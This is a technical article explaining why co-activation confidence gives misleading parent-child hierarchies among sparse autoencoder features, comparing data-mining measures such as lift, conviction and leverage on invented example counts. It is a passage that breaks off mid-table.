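# Why Co-activation Implication Misleads When Inferring Feature Hierarchies in Neural Networks

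## Features, co-activation and what a parent-child claim says

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network has learned by examining its activations, the lists of numbers it computes between input and output. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences.

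Researchers often arrange features in a hierarchy, with a general feature such as "animal" as the parent of a specific one such as "dog". The usual evidence is co-activation, meaning that the parent is active almost every time the child is. But the same pattern also appears between unrelated features and can be missing between related ones. The reasons depend on how SAEs produce features and on the different things people mean when they call one feature the parent of another.

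### How a sparse autoencoder works

Individual neurons are poor units of explanation because many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed cause is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction across many neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to try to recover those directions.

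Let x be an activation vector. The encoder turns x into a much longer list f(x), with one entry per feature, and the decoder rebuilds x from that list:

f(x) = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df(x) + b′

E and D are matrices of learned weights, b and b′ are learned offsets, and x̂ is the reconstruction. The function σ sets most entries of the list to zero and leaves none negative. Each column of D belongs to one feature and is called its decoder direction. Each active feature adds its decoder direction, multiplied by its activation strength, to the reconstruction.

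Training has to keep the reconstruction close to the original while using few features. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, a suite of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 language models, write the basic loss for one input as

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is λ times the number of non-zero entries in f(x). Older designs penalize the total activation strength instead. Neither version of the loss includes a term for meaning or hierarchy. If an SAE learns a "dog" feature and an "animal" feature, that is because the pair helped to reconstruct activations with a low sparsity penalty.

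McDougall and colleagues call the learned entries "latents" to distinguish them from the conceptual features that the language model itself may contain. "Feature" is the more common word for the learned entries, but the distinction matters because a learned entry belongs to one trained dictionary, and a larger dictionary may split it into several.

### Firing, density and L0

A feature fires on an input when its activation exceeds a threshold, usually zero. For a language model, an input is normally one token (a word or piece of a word) in its context. For a vision model, it is an image or a small patch of one.

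The choice of σ determines when a feature fires. ReLU, the simplest choice, replaces negative scores with zero, so whether a feature fires doesn't depend on the other features' scores. A TopK SAE keeps only the k highest scores on each input. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* that a feature with a positive score can then stay silent merely because others score higher. JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope 2 uses, gives each feature its own learned threshold. A faint trace of "animal" in an activation might therefore make the corresponding feature fire in one SAE but not in another.

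A feature's density is the share of inputs on which it fires. L0 is the average number of features that fire per input. It equals the sum of all the densities in the dictionary, so the average density is L0 divided by the number of features. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs with about 16,000 features and an L0 near 100, for an average density of about 0.6%, and others with about a million features and an L0 near 50, for an average of 0.005%. Individual features can be far from the average. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) examines one that fires on 20% of tokens.

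The set of inputs on which a feature fires, its firing set, can differ in both directions from the set of inputs its label describes. People usually name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, whereas a count of firings includes every input above the threshold, however weak the activation. Bricken and colleagues studied a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of their training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires, so the label is a good one. But the share rises from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% where its activation exceeds 5, so most of its weakest firings are on something other than Arabic. The feature also misses some Arabic. In several examples it doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", and a different Arabic-script feature fires instead.

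### Why researchers want a hierarchy

Training an SAE produces an unordered dictionary of features, now often hundreds of thousands to millions of them. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, argue that the bottleneck has moved from learning features to finding them. A person can examine only a small fraction, and the usual methods (reading a feature's top examples, searching for a known concept) work one query at a time. A hierarchy would let someone start from a few broad groups and work down to specific features.

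Knowing a feature's parents could also help with naming it. *CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE on image patches and labels each feature with the vocabulary entry whose text embedding is closest to the feature's decoder direction. This works for general features but fails for fine-grained ones, so *CFM* adds the parents' decoder directions to a child's before choosing its label. A wrongly assigned parent therefore affects the child's label.

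The third use is steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by turning features up or down. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, note that steering with an unordered dictionary requires finding and adjusting many features separately. With a hierarchy, one could choose a parent and adjust it together with all the features under it. This would also adjust any unrelated feature placed under that parent.

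These uses have different requirements for a parent-child link. A loose association may be enough for browsing, but naming requires the two features to share meaning, and steering requires the link to hold inside the model.

### Four things "p is a parent of c" can mean

The weakest parent-child claim is inclusion, which means that, on some collection of inputs, p fires whenever c does. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) defines hierarchical features this way, with p as the parent. In practice, researchers accept p firing nearly every time c does. Whether inclusion holds always depends on the corpus. If every dog in a set of photographs wears a collar, an accurate dog feature will fire only where an accurate collar feature fires, and "collar" will qualify as a parent of "dog". Adding enough photographs of dogs without collars would undo the relation without changing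 either concept.

A second claim is that c is a kind of p, as a dog is a kind of animal and tennis is a kind of sport. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) takes its working definition of these "is-a" relations from WordNet, a database of English word meanings that links each concept to more general ones, so "owl" leads up to "bird", then "animal" and finally "organism". Is-a relations don't depend on the corpus, and they support inferences. For example, whatever is true of all animals is true of dogs.

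Some hierarchies also include part-whole and similar relations. A tennis racket is not a kind of tennis or, strictly, a part of it, but it belongs to the game roughly as a shell belongs to a turtle. Grandien and colleagues allow both kinds and parts as children in their hierarchies, since in both cases the child is more specific and typically implies the parent. Wittenmayer and colleagues do the same, with "leatherback turtle" (a kind) and "turtle shell" (a part) as possible children of "turtle". This is a defensible choice for someone browsing a dictionary, but it means we can no longer infer that what is true of the parent is true of the child. For example, a racket doesn't have a scoring system, although tennis does. The child also implies the parent less reliably, because a racket can lie in a shop window or be for squash. Grandien and colleagues similarly note that one can be confident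 of seeing a racket without knowing which game it is for.

The strongest parent-child claim is that the network itself represents the relation and uses it to compute its output. Wittenmayer and colleagues lean towards this reading when they argue that relations discovered from data avoid a mismatch between imposed taxonomies and the representations the model actually uses. Co-activation cannot establish this claim. Bricken and colleagues warned that, because an SAE learns from activations alone, its features could in theory reflect structure in the training data that is irrelevant to how the network functions. They therefore tested features by intervention, for instance by setting the Arabic-script feature to zero and checking which predictions got worse. Showing that the network uses a relation between two features requires at least this kind of test.

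Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, show how far apart "represented" and "used" can be. They worked without SAEs. For known pairs such as Tokyo and Japan, they fitted linear maps from a language model's representation of the child to its representation of the parent, and from these derived a direction for each parent. They then ran two tests on branches of the hierarchy held out from fitting:

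- Accuracy is the share of children whose correct parent can be read off with these directions.
- Causality is the share of cases in which editing the child's representation makes a chosen new parent more probable than the old one. For "Paris is part of", the edit subtracts the direction for France and adds the one for Germany.

On a hierarchy of organisms, Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.90 for accuracy and 0.65 for causality, while Qwen3 14B scored 0.80 and 0.12. The parent was nearly as easy to read from the activations in Qwen3 14B, but intervening on it had little effect. A low causality score does not prove that the model ignores the relation, because the model might rely on other directions. The scores do show that finding a relation in the activations is not enough to establish that the model uses it.

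The implication test counts p as a parent of c if p fires on a large enough share of the inputs on which c fires. This tests only inclusion, the first of these claims. Inclusion may be a clue to the other three, but each needs its own evidence.

Even on the philosophical view that a concept is just its extension, the set of things to which it applies, the first two claims are the same only if firing sets match the extensions of the human concepts and the corpus is varied enough to separate dogs from collars. On that view, "a dog is an animal" means that the set of dogs lies inside the set of animals, which is what the test checks. Zhang and colleagues take roughly this view. They define concepts as sets of data points and treat a feature's firing set as a concept, whether or not people have a word for it. But they also write that the resulting order reflects the geometry of the learned activations,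 and not necessarily human semantics. The Arabic-script feature's firing set already fails to match the extension of the human concept, though it was one of the features that Bricken and colleagues picked for being easy to analyse.

Co-occurrence in text still evidently carries a good deal of information about which concepts are kinds of others. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* traces the hierarchical arrangement of concepts inside language models to how often words appear near one another. But that result concerns patterns across a whole vocabulary, while the implication test uses a single proportion for each pair of features.

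Researchers who use the test have acknowledged that it is narrow. Grandien and colleagues list seven requirements for a meaningful hierarchy and concede that the method they used to build most of their graphs captures only one. Cao and colleagues call the condition necessary but insufficient. Even "necessary" is slightly too strong for claims about meaning, because of absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire where a more specific one fires in its place. For example, "a dog is an animal" remains true even if the animal feature doesn't fire on half the dogs.

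### Counting firings for a pair of features

For each pair of features, the test uses only the information in a two-by-two table, which sorts inputs by whether the candidate parent fires and whether the candidate child fires. The counts below are invented for an "animal" feature and a "dog" feature on 100,000 inputs.

| | Dog fires | Dog silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Animal fires** | 950 (both) | 4,050 (parent only) | 5,000 |
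| **Animal silent** | 50 (child only) | 94,950 (neither) | 95,000 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

The totals give the densities, 5% for "animal" and 1% for "dog". These figures don't include activation strength, so a barely active "animal" feature counts as much as a strongly active one.

The test checks the rule from child to parent, that if "dog" fires, "animal" fires. This holds for 950 of the 1,000 inputs where "dog" fires, or 0.95, a proportion data miners call the confidence of the rule. The rule from parent to child holds for only 950 of 5,000 inputs, or 0.19, as expected when most animals are not dogs. The two directions are easy to confuse because diagrams of hierarchies usually draw the arrow from parent to child, while the inference goes from child to parent. In this example, the confidence from child to parent depends only on the 950 inputs where both features fire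 and the 50 where "dog" fires without "animal". The other two cells hold 99% of the inputs, and moving inputs between them would change how common "animal" is without changing the test result.

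## How the implication test turns activations into a hierarchy

To build a hierarchy, researchers repeat this calculation for many pairs of features, keep the pairs with high enough confidence and draw each one as a link. They have to choose what counts as an input, when a feature counts as active, how to score a pair, where to set the threshold and which links to keep.

### The same rule in text mining

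Text miners applied this rule to words long before anyone applied it to SAE features. Sanderson and Croft (1999), in *Deriving concept hierarchies from text*, wanted to present search results as nested menus, with general terms leading to more specific ones. They defined a term x as subsuming a term y if

P(x|y) = 1 and P(y|x) < 1

Here P(x|y) is the share of documents containing y that also contain x. The first condition means that y never occurs without x, and the second means that x sometimes occurs without y. Therefore x is the more frequent term, and Sanderson and Croft made it the parent because earlier work had assumed that terms found in more documents are more general.

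Many pairs narrowly failed the first condition because y occurred in a few documents without x. Sanderson and Croft therefore relaxed that condition to P(x|y) ≥ 0.8 and left the second unchanged. With this change, the parent is no longer always the more frequent term. Suppose y occurs in 100 documents, x in 90 and both in 85. Then P(x|y) is 0.85 and P(y|x) is 0.94, so each term subsumes the other.

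They applied the rule to a small vocabulary. For each query they took the 500 top-ranked documents, so that ambiguous words would mostly have one sense. They started with the terms of an expanded query and added words and phrases from the most relevant passage of each document. They kept an added term only if at least a tenth of its occurrences in the collection were in the retrieved documents. This filter removed words that are common throughout the collection, which could otherwise become parents of almost any term. About 2,420 terms remained per query, giving 5.9 million ordered pairs, of which about 200 passed the rule.

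Some links were still odd. For a query about electric cars, the hierarchy connected "safety" with "energy", and "average fuel economy standard" with "electric vehicles". According to *Discovering and Comparing Topic Hierarchies*, a later study of such methods, subsumption works well on sets of fairly similar documents but less well on larger sets. SAE researchers usually apply the test to large, mixed corpora, and a trained dictionary has no built-in filter for features that are active everywhere.

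### Recording activations

The researcher runs the model on a corpus, passes the activations through the SAE and records which features fire on each input. Two features co-fire whenever they are active on the same input, so the size of an input affects which features co-fire.

Wittenmayer and colleagues count by image patch, and use "field" and "cow" to explain why. Photographs of cows often show fields, so if each photograph were one input, the field feature would fire on most of the inputs where the cow feature does, and could become its parent. Counting by patch separates the two features as long as the cow feature fires on patches of cow and the field feature on patches of grass. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because vision transformers mix information between patches, much as language models carry information from earlier words into each token. A feature for farm scenes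 could therefore still fire on the cow's own patches.

The corpus also has to be large enough for rare features. Wittenmayer and colleagues use about 2 billion patches for 8,192 features, with 12 active per patch on average, so the average feature fires about 3 million times. Larger dictionaries and smaller samples give far fewer activations per feature. In the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs with a million features, the average feature fires only 50 times per million tokens, and some will fire far less often.

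### Deciding when a feature fires

Cao and colleagues object that, with the usual cutoff of zero, a parent's weak, possibly accidental activations count as genuine. They say the test is extremely sensitive to such choices.

Raising the parent's cutoff can never increase confidence, because it can only remove inputs where both features fire and doesn't change how often the child fires. Raising the child's cutoff can lower both the number of inputs where the child fires and the number where both fire, so confidence can move either way. Suppose "animal" activates above zero on 980 of the 1,000 tokens where "dog" fires, but below 0.5 on 300 of those 980. Confidence is 0.98 if the parent's cutoff is zero and 0.68 if it is 0.5, although neither feature has changed.

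In some SAEs, whether a feature fires even depends on unrelated inputs. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use an activation function called BatchTopK for their SAEs on Google's Gemma 2 2B, as Wittenmayer and colleagues do for images. BatchTopK processes a batch of B inputs together and keeps the B × K highest activations in the whole batch:

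f(x) stays if f(x) ≥ τ(X), and otherwise becomes 0

Here X is the batch of activations and τ(X) is the (B × K)th largest value in it. This gives K active features per input on average, while allowing complicated inputs to have more. But a dog feature with an activation of 2 would fire in a batch whose cutoff is 1.5 and not in one whose cutoff is 2.5, even if the token and its context are identical. Shuffling the corpus into different batches would therefore change the co-firing counts.

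After training, Bussmann and colleagues replace the batch cutoff with one fixed threshold for all features, set to preserve the average number of active features. Wittenmayer and colleagues also use an estimated threshold that imitates the sparsity of training. Whether a feature fires then no longer depends on the batch. However, preserving the average doesn't preserve each feature's density, and the implication test depends on individual features.

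In *MetaSAEs*, a study of how to train features that overlap less, Levinson (2026) set a separate threshold for each feature. Levinson calibrated the thresholds on 5 million tokens, choosing for each feature the one that came closest to reproducing its firing rate under BatchTopK. A feature then fires if its encoder score exceeds its threshold, regardless of what else is in the batch. With the thresholds fixed, Levinson counted co-firings among 20,480 features on 35 million new tokens.

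This is a better basis for the test because it keeps each feature's density close to its value under BatchTopK. But a feature may not fire on the same tokens as before, so two features could keep their densities and still co-fire more or less often, which would change the confidence of the implication between them.

### Counting and scoring pairs

Let F be a table with one row per input and one column per feature, containing 1 where the feature fires and 0 where it doesn't. The matrix product FᵀF contains every count used in the test. Its entry for two different features is the number of inputs on which both fire, and its diagonal entries show how many inputs each feature fires on. There are 67 million ordered pairs to check for 8,192 features, and about a trillion for a million features.

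One way to reduce this number is to compare features only between SAEs of different sizes, treating those in the smaller SAE as candidate parents. Bricken and colleagues did this, as did Bussmann and colleagues, who used SAEs with 30 to 10,000 features from a small model trained on children's stories. This also sets the direction of each link in advance, on the assumption that smaller SAEs learn more general features.

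Wittenmayer and colleagues instead look for links within one dictionary. They use a Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann and colleagues introduced. In this design, a small first group of features has to reconstruct the activation on its own, so does a larger group that includes the first, and so on. This encourages the early features to be general but doesn't specify which later features belong under them.

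The simplest score is confidence, which Cao and colleagues call activation coverage. Their condition for a link from parent p to child c is

n(p, c) / n(c) > τ

where n(p, c) counts co-firings, n(c) counts the child's firings and τ is the chosen threshold.

Wittenmayer and colleagues weight each input by the child's activation strength. Writing c(x) for the strength of c on input x, their score is

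C(p, c) = [Σ c(x) over inputs where both fire] / [Σ c(x) over inputs where c fires]

The weighting can raise or lower the score. Suppose a child fires strongly, at strength 10, on 100 inputs and weakly, at strength 1, on 900. If the parent fires on all the strong inputs and 600 of the weak ones, ordinary confidence is 0.70 and the weighted score is 1,600/1,900, or 0.84. If the parent fires on all the weak inputs and none of the strong ones, confidence is 0.90 and the weighted score is 0.47. The weighting helps when a feature's weak firings have little to do with its label. But the formula uses only the child's strength, so a barely active parent counts as much as a strongly active one.

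Masked cosine similarity uses the strengths of both features. Bricken and colleagues introduced it to trace how the features of a small dictionary split in larger ones. Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of activations are proportional and 0 when the two features never fire together. "Masked" means that the calculation includes only the inputs on which one particular feature fires. If that feature is c, the formula is

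cos(p, c) = Σ p(x)c(x) / √(Σ p(x)² × Σ c(x)²)

where every sum runs over the inputs on which c fires. Bricken and colleagues computed this once over p's inputs and once over c's, and kept the larger value. The result doesn't depend on which feature comes first, so it contains no information about which should be the parent. The sizes of the dictionaries have to decide that.

Bussmann and colleagues keep only the calculation over the child's inputs, which gives the score a direction. They then multiply it by the child's maximum activation divided by the parent's, hoping to reduce the influence of features that barely activate. Because this ratio can be greater than 1, a child whose maximum is twice its parent's reaches a score of 0.6 with a cosine of 0.3.

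Cao and colleagues treat masked cosine similarity as a version of the implication test, which is largely justified mathematically. If each feature has the same strength every time it fires, the cosine over the child's inputs equals the square root of confidence. A cosine of 0.6 corresponds to a confidence of 0.36, so the parent could be inactive on almost two-thirds of the child's inputs.

When strengths vary, the cosine is also higher if the two features are strong on the same inputs. This is a weak safeguard, because the formula doesn't subtract the features' average strengths, as a correlation would. If a parent fires on every input with constant strength, and a child has strength 1 on half of its inputs and 3 on the other half, the cosine is 0.89 even though the parent's activation carries no information about the child.

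### Choosing a threshold

The researcher next decides how high a score has to be. The published choices differ in both the score and the threshold:

| Source | Score | Threshold | How the researchers chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanderson and Croft | Share of the child's documents that contain the parent | 0.8 | Informal analysis of term pairs |
| Bricken and colleagues | Larger of the two masked cosines | About 0.4 | To keep the graph small enough to draw while still showing how features split |
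| Bussmann and colleagues | Masked cosine over the child's inputs, scaled by maximum activations | 0.6 | As a more conservative value than the original |
| Wittenmayer and colleagues | Share of the child's total activation that falls where the parent fires | 0.75 | Lowest value that avoided spurious children on inspection |

The scores in this table are on different scales, so a higher threshold doesn't always mean a stricter test. For features with constant strength, a threshold of 0.4 on the masked cosine corresponds to a share of 0.16.

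None of these choices is based on a measured error rate. Judging by the results is sensible for an exploratory tool, and Wittenmayer and colleagues report that a threshold of 0.75 transfers well between SAEs and datasets. But a person can inspect only a small part of a graph with thousands of features, and the rest may contain spurious links. Raising the threshold also helps only if spurious links tend to score lower than genuine ones.

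### Five pairs that pass

The invented pairs below show why that assumption can fail. Each comes from a sample of 1,000,000 tokens, and the last column gives ordinary confidence.

| Pair | Child | Candidate parent | Child fires | Parent fires | Both fire | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dog | Animal | 1,000 | 20,000 | 980 | 0.98 |
| B | Dog | An independent, almost always active feature | 1,000 | 950,000 | 950 | 0.95 |
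| C | Dog | A dense feature without clear meaning | 1,000 | 200,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 |
| D | Some feature | Its near-duplicate | 1,000 | 1,050 | 950 | 0.95 |
| E | A very rare feature | Another very rare feature | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 |

Pair A is the kind of link a researcher hopes to find. In pair B, the parent fires on 95% of all tokens and has no connection with dogs, so it also fires on 95% of dog tokens. The parent in pair C fires on 20% of tokens, the same density as the feature that Cao and colleagues examined. The two features in pair D fire on almost the same tokens, and neither is usefully more general than the other. Pair E is based on three co-firings.

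All five pairs pass at a threshold of 0.9. They also satisfy Sanderson and Croft's relaxed rule, since in every pair the parent fires at least once without the child. If each child always fires at the same strength, the weighted score equals confidence, so all five also pass at Wittenmayer and colleagues' threshold.

Raising the threshold can't isolate pair A, the intended link to "animal", because pairs C and E have perfect confidence and pass any threshold. A threshold of 0.96 removes B and D, and 0.99 removes A as well. Of the two pairs that remain, one links to a feature without clear meaning and the other is based on three tokens.

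### From links to a graph

The passing pairs don't automatically form a hierarchy. If all the features belong to one dictionary, pair D produces a loop, because the confidence in the opposite direction is 950/1,050, or 0.905, and each feature is therefore the other's parent. One could break the loop by making the more frequent feature the parent, but then the choice of which concept is more general would depend on a difference of 50 firings. Wittenmayer and colleagues describe their graph as typically free of loops. This is an observation about their result, since a threshold on the score alone doesn't rule loops out.

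Pairs A, B and C also give "dog" three parents. Wittenmayer and colleagues allow multiple parents, which makes sense when a concept belongs to several categories. But with their naming method, the two unrelated parents would also affect the label for "dog".

Others keep only one parent per child. Bussmann and colleagues choose the one with the highest score to make the graph easier to read, and acknowledge that this hides some of the structure. In *From Atoms to Trees*, Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026) train four SAEs of increasing size together. Every 5,000 training steps, they choose as each feature's parent the most similar feature in the next smaller SAE. They give no parent to the 20% of features with the weakest matches, so that independent concepts don't have to fit into the hierarchy.

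One similarity measure Luo and colleagues consider is the share of examples on which both features fire. For a given child, this ranks candidate parents in the same order as confidence does, because the child's firing count is the same in every comparison. In the example, "dog" co-fires 1,000 times with the feature in pair C, 980 times with "animal" and 950 times with the feature in pair B. Choosing the best match would therefore keep the feature in pair C, which has no clear meaning, and discard "animal". By default, Luo and colleagues compare encoder vectors instead, which avoids this bias, though they report similar results across measures in their experiments.

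Researchers can also prune the graph by density. Sanderson and Croft removed very infrequent terms, and Bricken and colleagues left out features with extremely low density. Such a rule could eliminate pair E, but it would also remove genuine concepts that are rare. Further pruning may remove links that longer paths already imply, or parents with very many children.

The remaining links usually form a network in which features can have several parents, so drawing it as a tree requires further simplification. Bricken and colleagues found that features could merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next. Bussmann and colleagues present their trees as a way to find groups of features that may show absorption, and warn against reading the trees as comprehensive representations of the model. The drawing also leaves out the counts behind each link. "Animal" and the feature in pair B would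 have the same arrow to "dog", although "animal" fires on 2% of tokens and the other feature on 95%.

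## What lift and null-invariant measures reveal about feature pairs

"Animal" and the almost always active feature get the same arrow to "dog" because confidence doesn't account for how common the parent is. Data miners ran into this problem in the 1990s when searching shop records for rules such as "people who buy tea also buy coffee", and have since proposed dozens of other measures. Several would remove the link in pair B, but many also penalize the pattern that a general parent and a specific child should produce, so none can simply replace confidence.

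### Confidence ignores the parent's density

Data miners call the second half of an "if c, then p" rule its consequent. In the implication test, the consequent is the candidate parent. If the two features are statistically independent, c's firing doesn't change the chance that p fires, so

P(p|c) = P(p)

and confidence equals the parent's density. The parent in pair B will therefore have a confidence of about 0.95 with every feature it has nothing to do with. At a threshold of 0.9, it could become the parent of most of the dictionary.

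*Beyond Market Baskets* (Brin, Motwani and Silverstein, 1997) gives the standard example, in which 25% of a grocer's customers buy tea, 90% buy coffee and 20% buy both. The rule "if tea, then coffee" has a confidence of 0.20/0.25, or 0.8. That seems high, but it is below the 90% rate among all customers, so tea buyers are less likely than average to buy coffee. Confidence can therefore be high even when the association is negative.

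Brin and colleagues found a similar problem in census data on 30,370 people. With a minimum confidence of 0.5, they got one rule that most people over 40 have never served in the military and another that most people aged 40 or younger haven't either. Both are true because most people have never served, but neither shows how age and military service are related. Veterans were less than half as common in the younger group as they would be if age and service were independent. Pair B has the same problem, since its parent is just as common where "dog" is silent as where "dog" fires.

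Ignoring the base rate can also hide a real association. *Association Analysis*, a textbook chapter, illustrates this with 1,000 people, of whom 200 drink tea and 120 use honey. Half of the tea drinkers use honey, so "if tea, then honey" has a confidence of only 0.5 and would fail most thresholds. But only 12% of all the people use honey, so the association is strong. Absorption could produce the same result in an SAE. If "animal" fired on 2% of all tokens but on only half of dog tokens, "if dog, then animal" would fail the same thresholds, even though "animal" would be 25 times as common on dog tokens as in the corpus overall.

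Research on hypernyms (more general words, as "fish" is to "cod") offers a close parallel. *More than just Frequency?* (Bott, Schlechtweg and Schulte im Walde, 2021) compared methods that use patterns in text to predict which of two related words is more general. For both English and German, the predictions of three methods strongly overlapped with those from simply choosing the more frequent word. One of the three, WeedsPrec, computes the share of one word's contexts, weighted by their importance to that word, that the other word also has. This is the same formula as Wittenmayer and colleagues' weighted score, with contexts in place of image patches. Frequency is a useful clue because general words are often common. But "dog" is more common than "mammal", and a method that mostly tracks frequency will tend to get such pairs backwards.

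### Lift, leverage and conviction

The obvious remedy is to compare the data with what independence would predict. Three common measures do this in different ways:

- Lift = P(p|c) / P(p)
- Leverage = P(p and c) − P(p) × P(c)
- Conviction = (1 − P(p)) / (1 − P(p|c))

Lift is how often two features co-fire divided by how often they would co-fire if they were independent. Brin and colleagues called it "interest". In pair A, "dog" fires on 1,000 tokens and "animal" on 2% of all tokens, so we would expect 20 co-firings by chance. There are 980, so the lift is 49. A lift of 1 means the features are independent, and a lift below 1 means they co-fire less often than expected by chance. For tea and coffee, the lift is 0.89.

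Leverage is the difference between the actual and expected co-firing frequencies, rather than their ratio. Multiplying it by the number of tokens gives the number of extra co-firings, which is 980 − 20 = 960 for pair A.

Conviction divides the number of exceptions to a rule expected under independence by the number observed. If "dog" and "animal" were independent, "dog" would fire without "animal" on 980 tokens. It does so on only 20, so conviction is 980/20, which also happens to be 49. Unlike lift and leverage, conviction depends on the direction of the rule. For the reverse rule, "if animal, then dog", it is 0.999/0.951, or 1.05, because "dog" doesn't fire on the great majority of animal tokens.

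The table applies these measures to the five pairs, again using a sample of 1,000,000 tokens.

| Pair | Parent's density | Confidence | Lift | Extra co-firings | Conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dog, animal | 2% | 0.98 | 49 | 960 | 49 |
| B: dog, almost always active feature | 95% | 0.95 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C: dog, dense feature without clear meaning | 20% | 1.00 | 5 | 800 | Infinite |
| D: near-duplicates | 0.105% | 0.95 | 905 | 949 | 20 |
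| E: two very rare features | 0.0004% | 1.00 | 250,000 | 3 | Infinite |

All three measures correctly show that the features in pair B fire together about as often as chance predicts. This improves on confidence and takes almost no extra computation, because the densities are already on the diagonal of the co-firing table. But lift ranks pair E first, leverage ranks pair A first, and conviction ties pairs C and E for first because neither has any exceptions.

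Some of this disagreement arises because "strong association" is ambiguous. Duan, Street and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting the Right Correlation Measure for Binary Data*, note that people disagree about whether an association is stronger when one event raises the probability of another from 0.01% to 10% or from 50% to 90%. Lift is higher for the first case (1,000 versus 1.8). Conviction is higher for the second (5 versus 1.1) because it accounts for exceptions, and the first rule still fails 90% of the time. The second case is clearly the better candidate for inclusion, because a parent that is inactive on 90% of the inputs that activate its child doesn't include the child.

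Conviction therefore suits the implication test better than lift does, but its scale is awkward. One exception in pair C would lower its conviction from infinity to 800, and a pair can have infinite conviction with three co-firings or a thousand. The certainty factor, 1 − 1/conviction, is easier to work with. It is the share of expected exceptions that don't occur. Its value is 0 for pair B, 0.98 for A and 1 for C, so it corrects for the base rate but doesn't rank "animal" above the dense feature.

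Leverage ranks these pairs sensibly mainly because the children in pairs A to D all fire 1,000 times. The number of extra co-firings cannot exceed the child's total firings, so leverage favours frequent features. Suppose a child fires on 100,000 tokens, its candidate parent fires on 90% of the corpus, and they co-fire 92,000 times. That is 2,000 more than expected, about twice the figure for pair A, although the child's firing raises the parent's probability only from 0.90 to 0.92. Dividing leverage by the child's density removes this bias and gives P(p|c) − P(p), called added value, which is 0.96 for pair A and 0.02 for the new pair.

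### Lift cannot tell parent from child

Swapping p and c leaves lift unchanged, because it depends only on how often the features co-fire and on the product of their densities. "Dog" and "animal" have a lift of 49 whichever we treat as the parent. Brin and colleagues considered this an advantage, because they wanted to find correlations and thought confidence didn't separate correlation from directional implication. To infer a hierarchy, however, we also need to know which feature is the parent, and lift can't be used to determine that.

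A better correlation measure wouldn't solve this. Duan and colleagues compared 18 measures, and five of them, including leverage but not lift, met all of their mandatory and desired criteria. All five can be calculated from the actual and expected co-occurrence frequencies, plus the sample size in some cases, and none of these quantities changes when we swap the features.

High lift doesn't establish inclusion in either direction. Han, Kamber and Pei (2018), in *Data Mining*, give an example in which 100 transactions contain both of two items, 1,000 contain only the first, 1,000 contain only the second, and 100,000 contain neither. The lift is 8.44, but each item is present in only 9% of the transactions that contain the other. Han and colleagues treat the lift as misleading, although it is correct, since 9% is about eight times the base rate of 1.1%. But if these items were features, neither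 would be a plausible parent of the other, so lift can supplement confidence but not replace it.

### Lift penalizes general parents

Confidence can't exceed 1, so lift can't exceed 1 divided by the parent's density. Suppose "dog" perfectly implied "mammal", which fires on 0.5% of tokens, "animal", which fires on 2%, and "noun", which fires on 20%. The lifts would be 200, 50 and 5, falling as the parent becomes more general even though each link is equally reliable.

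This makes a minimum lift a risky way to remove links like the one in pair C. Requiring a lift of at least 10 would remove that link, but it would also remove every other link whose parent has a density above 10%, whatever the parent's relation to the child. One would expect such parents near the top of a hierarchy.

Ranking by lift has a related effect. For a given child, lift is proportional to P(c|p), the share of the parent's firings that fall on the child, since

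lift = P(c|p) / P(c)

and P(c) is the same for every candidate parent. Choosing the parent with the highest lift therefore means choosing the one that does the least besides accompany the child. If all the candidates are genuine ancestors, this is useful, because it picks "mammal" over "animal" and "animal" over "noun". But if the dictionary contains a near-duplicate of "dog", the near-duplicate will usually win, as the lift of 905 for pair D suggests.

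One could try to correct for the ceiling by rescaling lift so that it runs from 0 to 1. Hahsler (2015), in *A Probabilistic Comparison of Commonly Used Interest Measures for Association Rules*, lists a standardized version of this kind, which subtracts the lowest lift possible given the two densities and divides by the distance between the lowest and highest possible values. But in all five pairs the parent is the more frequent feature and the two densities add up to less than 1, and in that case the formula simplifies to

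standardized lift = (n(p, c) − 1) / (n(c) − 1)

This is almost exactly confidence, because the parent's density has cancelled out, and pair B is back at 0.95. Dividing by the parent's density both creates the ceiling and corrects for the base rate, so removing the ceiling completely also removes the correction.

### Lift is unstable for rare features

When two features are both rare, they are expected to co-fire so rarely that even one coincidence produces a large lift. An average feature in the million-feature Gemma Scope 2 SAEs fires 50 times per million tokens. Two such features would co-fire an expected 0.0025 times in that many tokens if they were independent. If they co-fire once, their lift is 400, more than eight times the lift of "dog" and "animal". Pair E is an extreme case, with a lift of 250,000 from three co-firings. The size of the lift doesn't measure the strength of the evidence,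 so a significance test is needed to determine whether three co-firings are enough to rule out coincidence.

One simple remedy is to add a small constant to the actual and expected counts before dividing. Duan and colleagues describe a measure of this kind, called BCPNN, that medical researchers favour. It takes the logarithm of the adjusted ratio, and the usual constant for fairly clean data is half a co-occurrence. Without the logarithm, the adjusted lifts are:

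| Pair | Lift | Lift after adding 0.5 to both counts |
|---|---|---|
| A | 49 | 48 |
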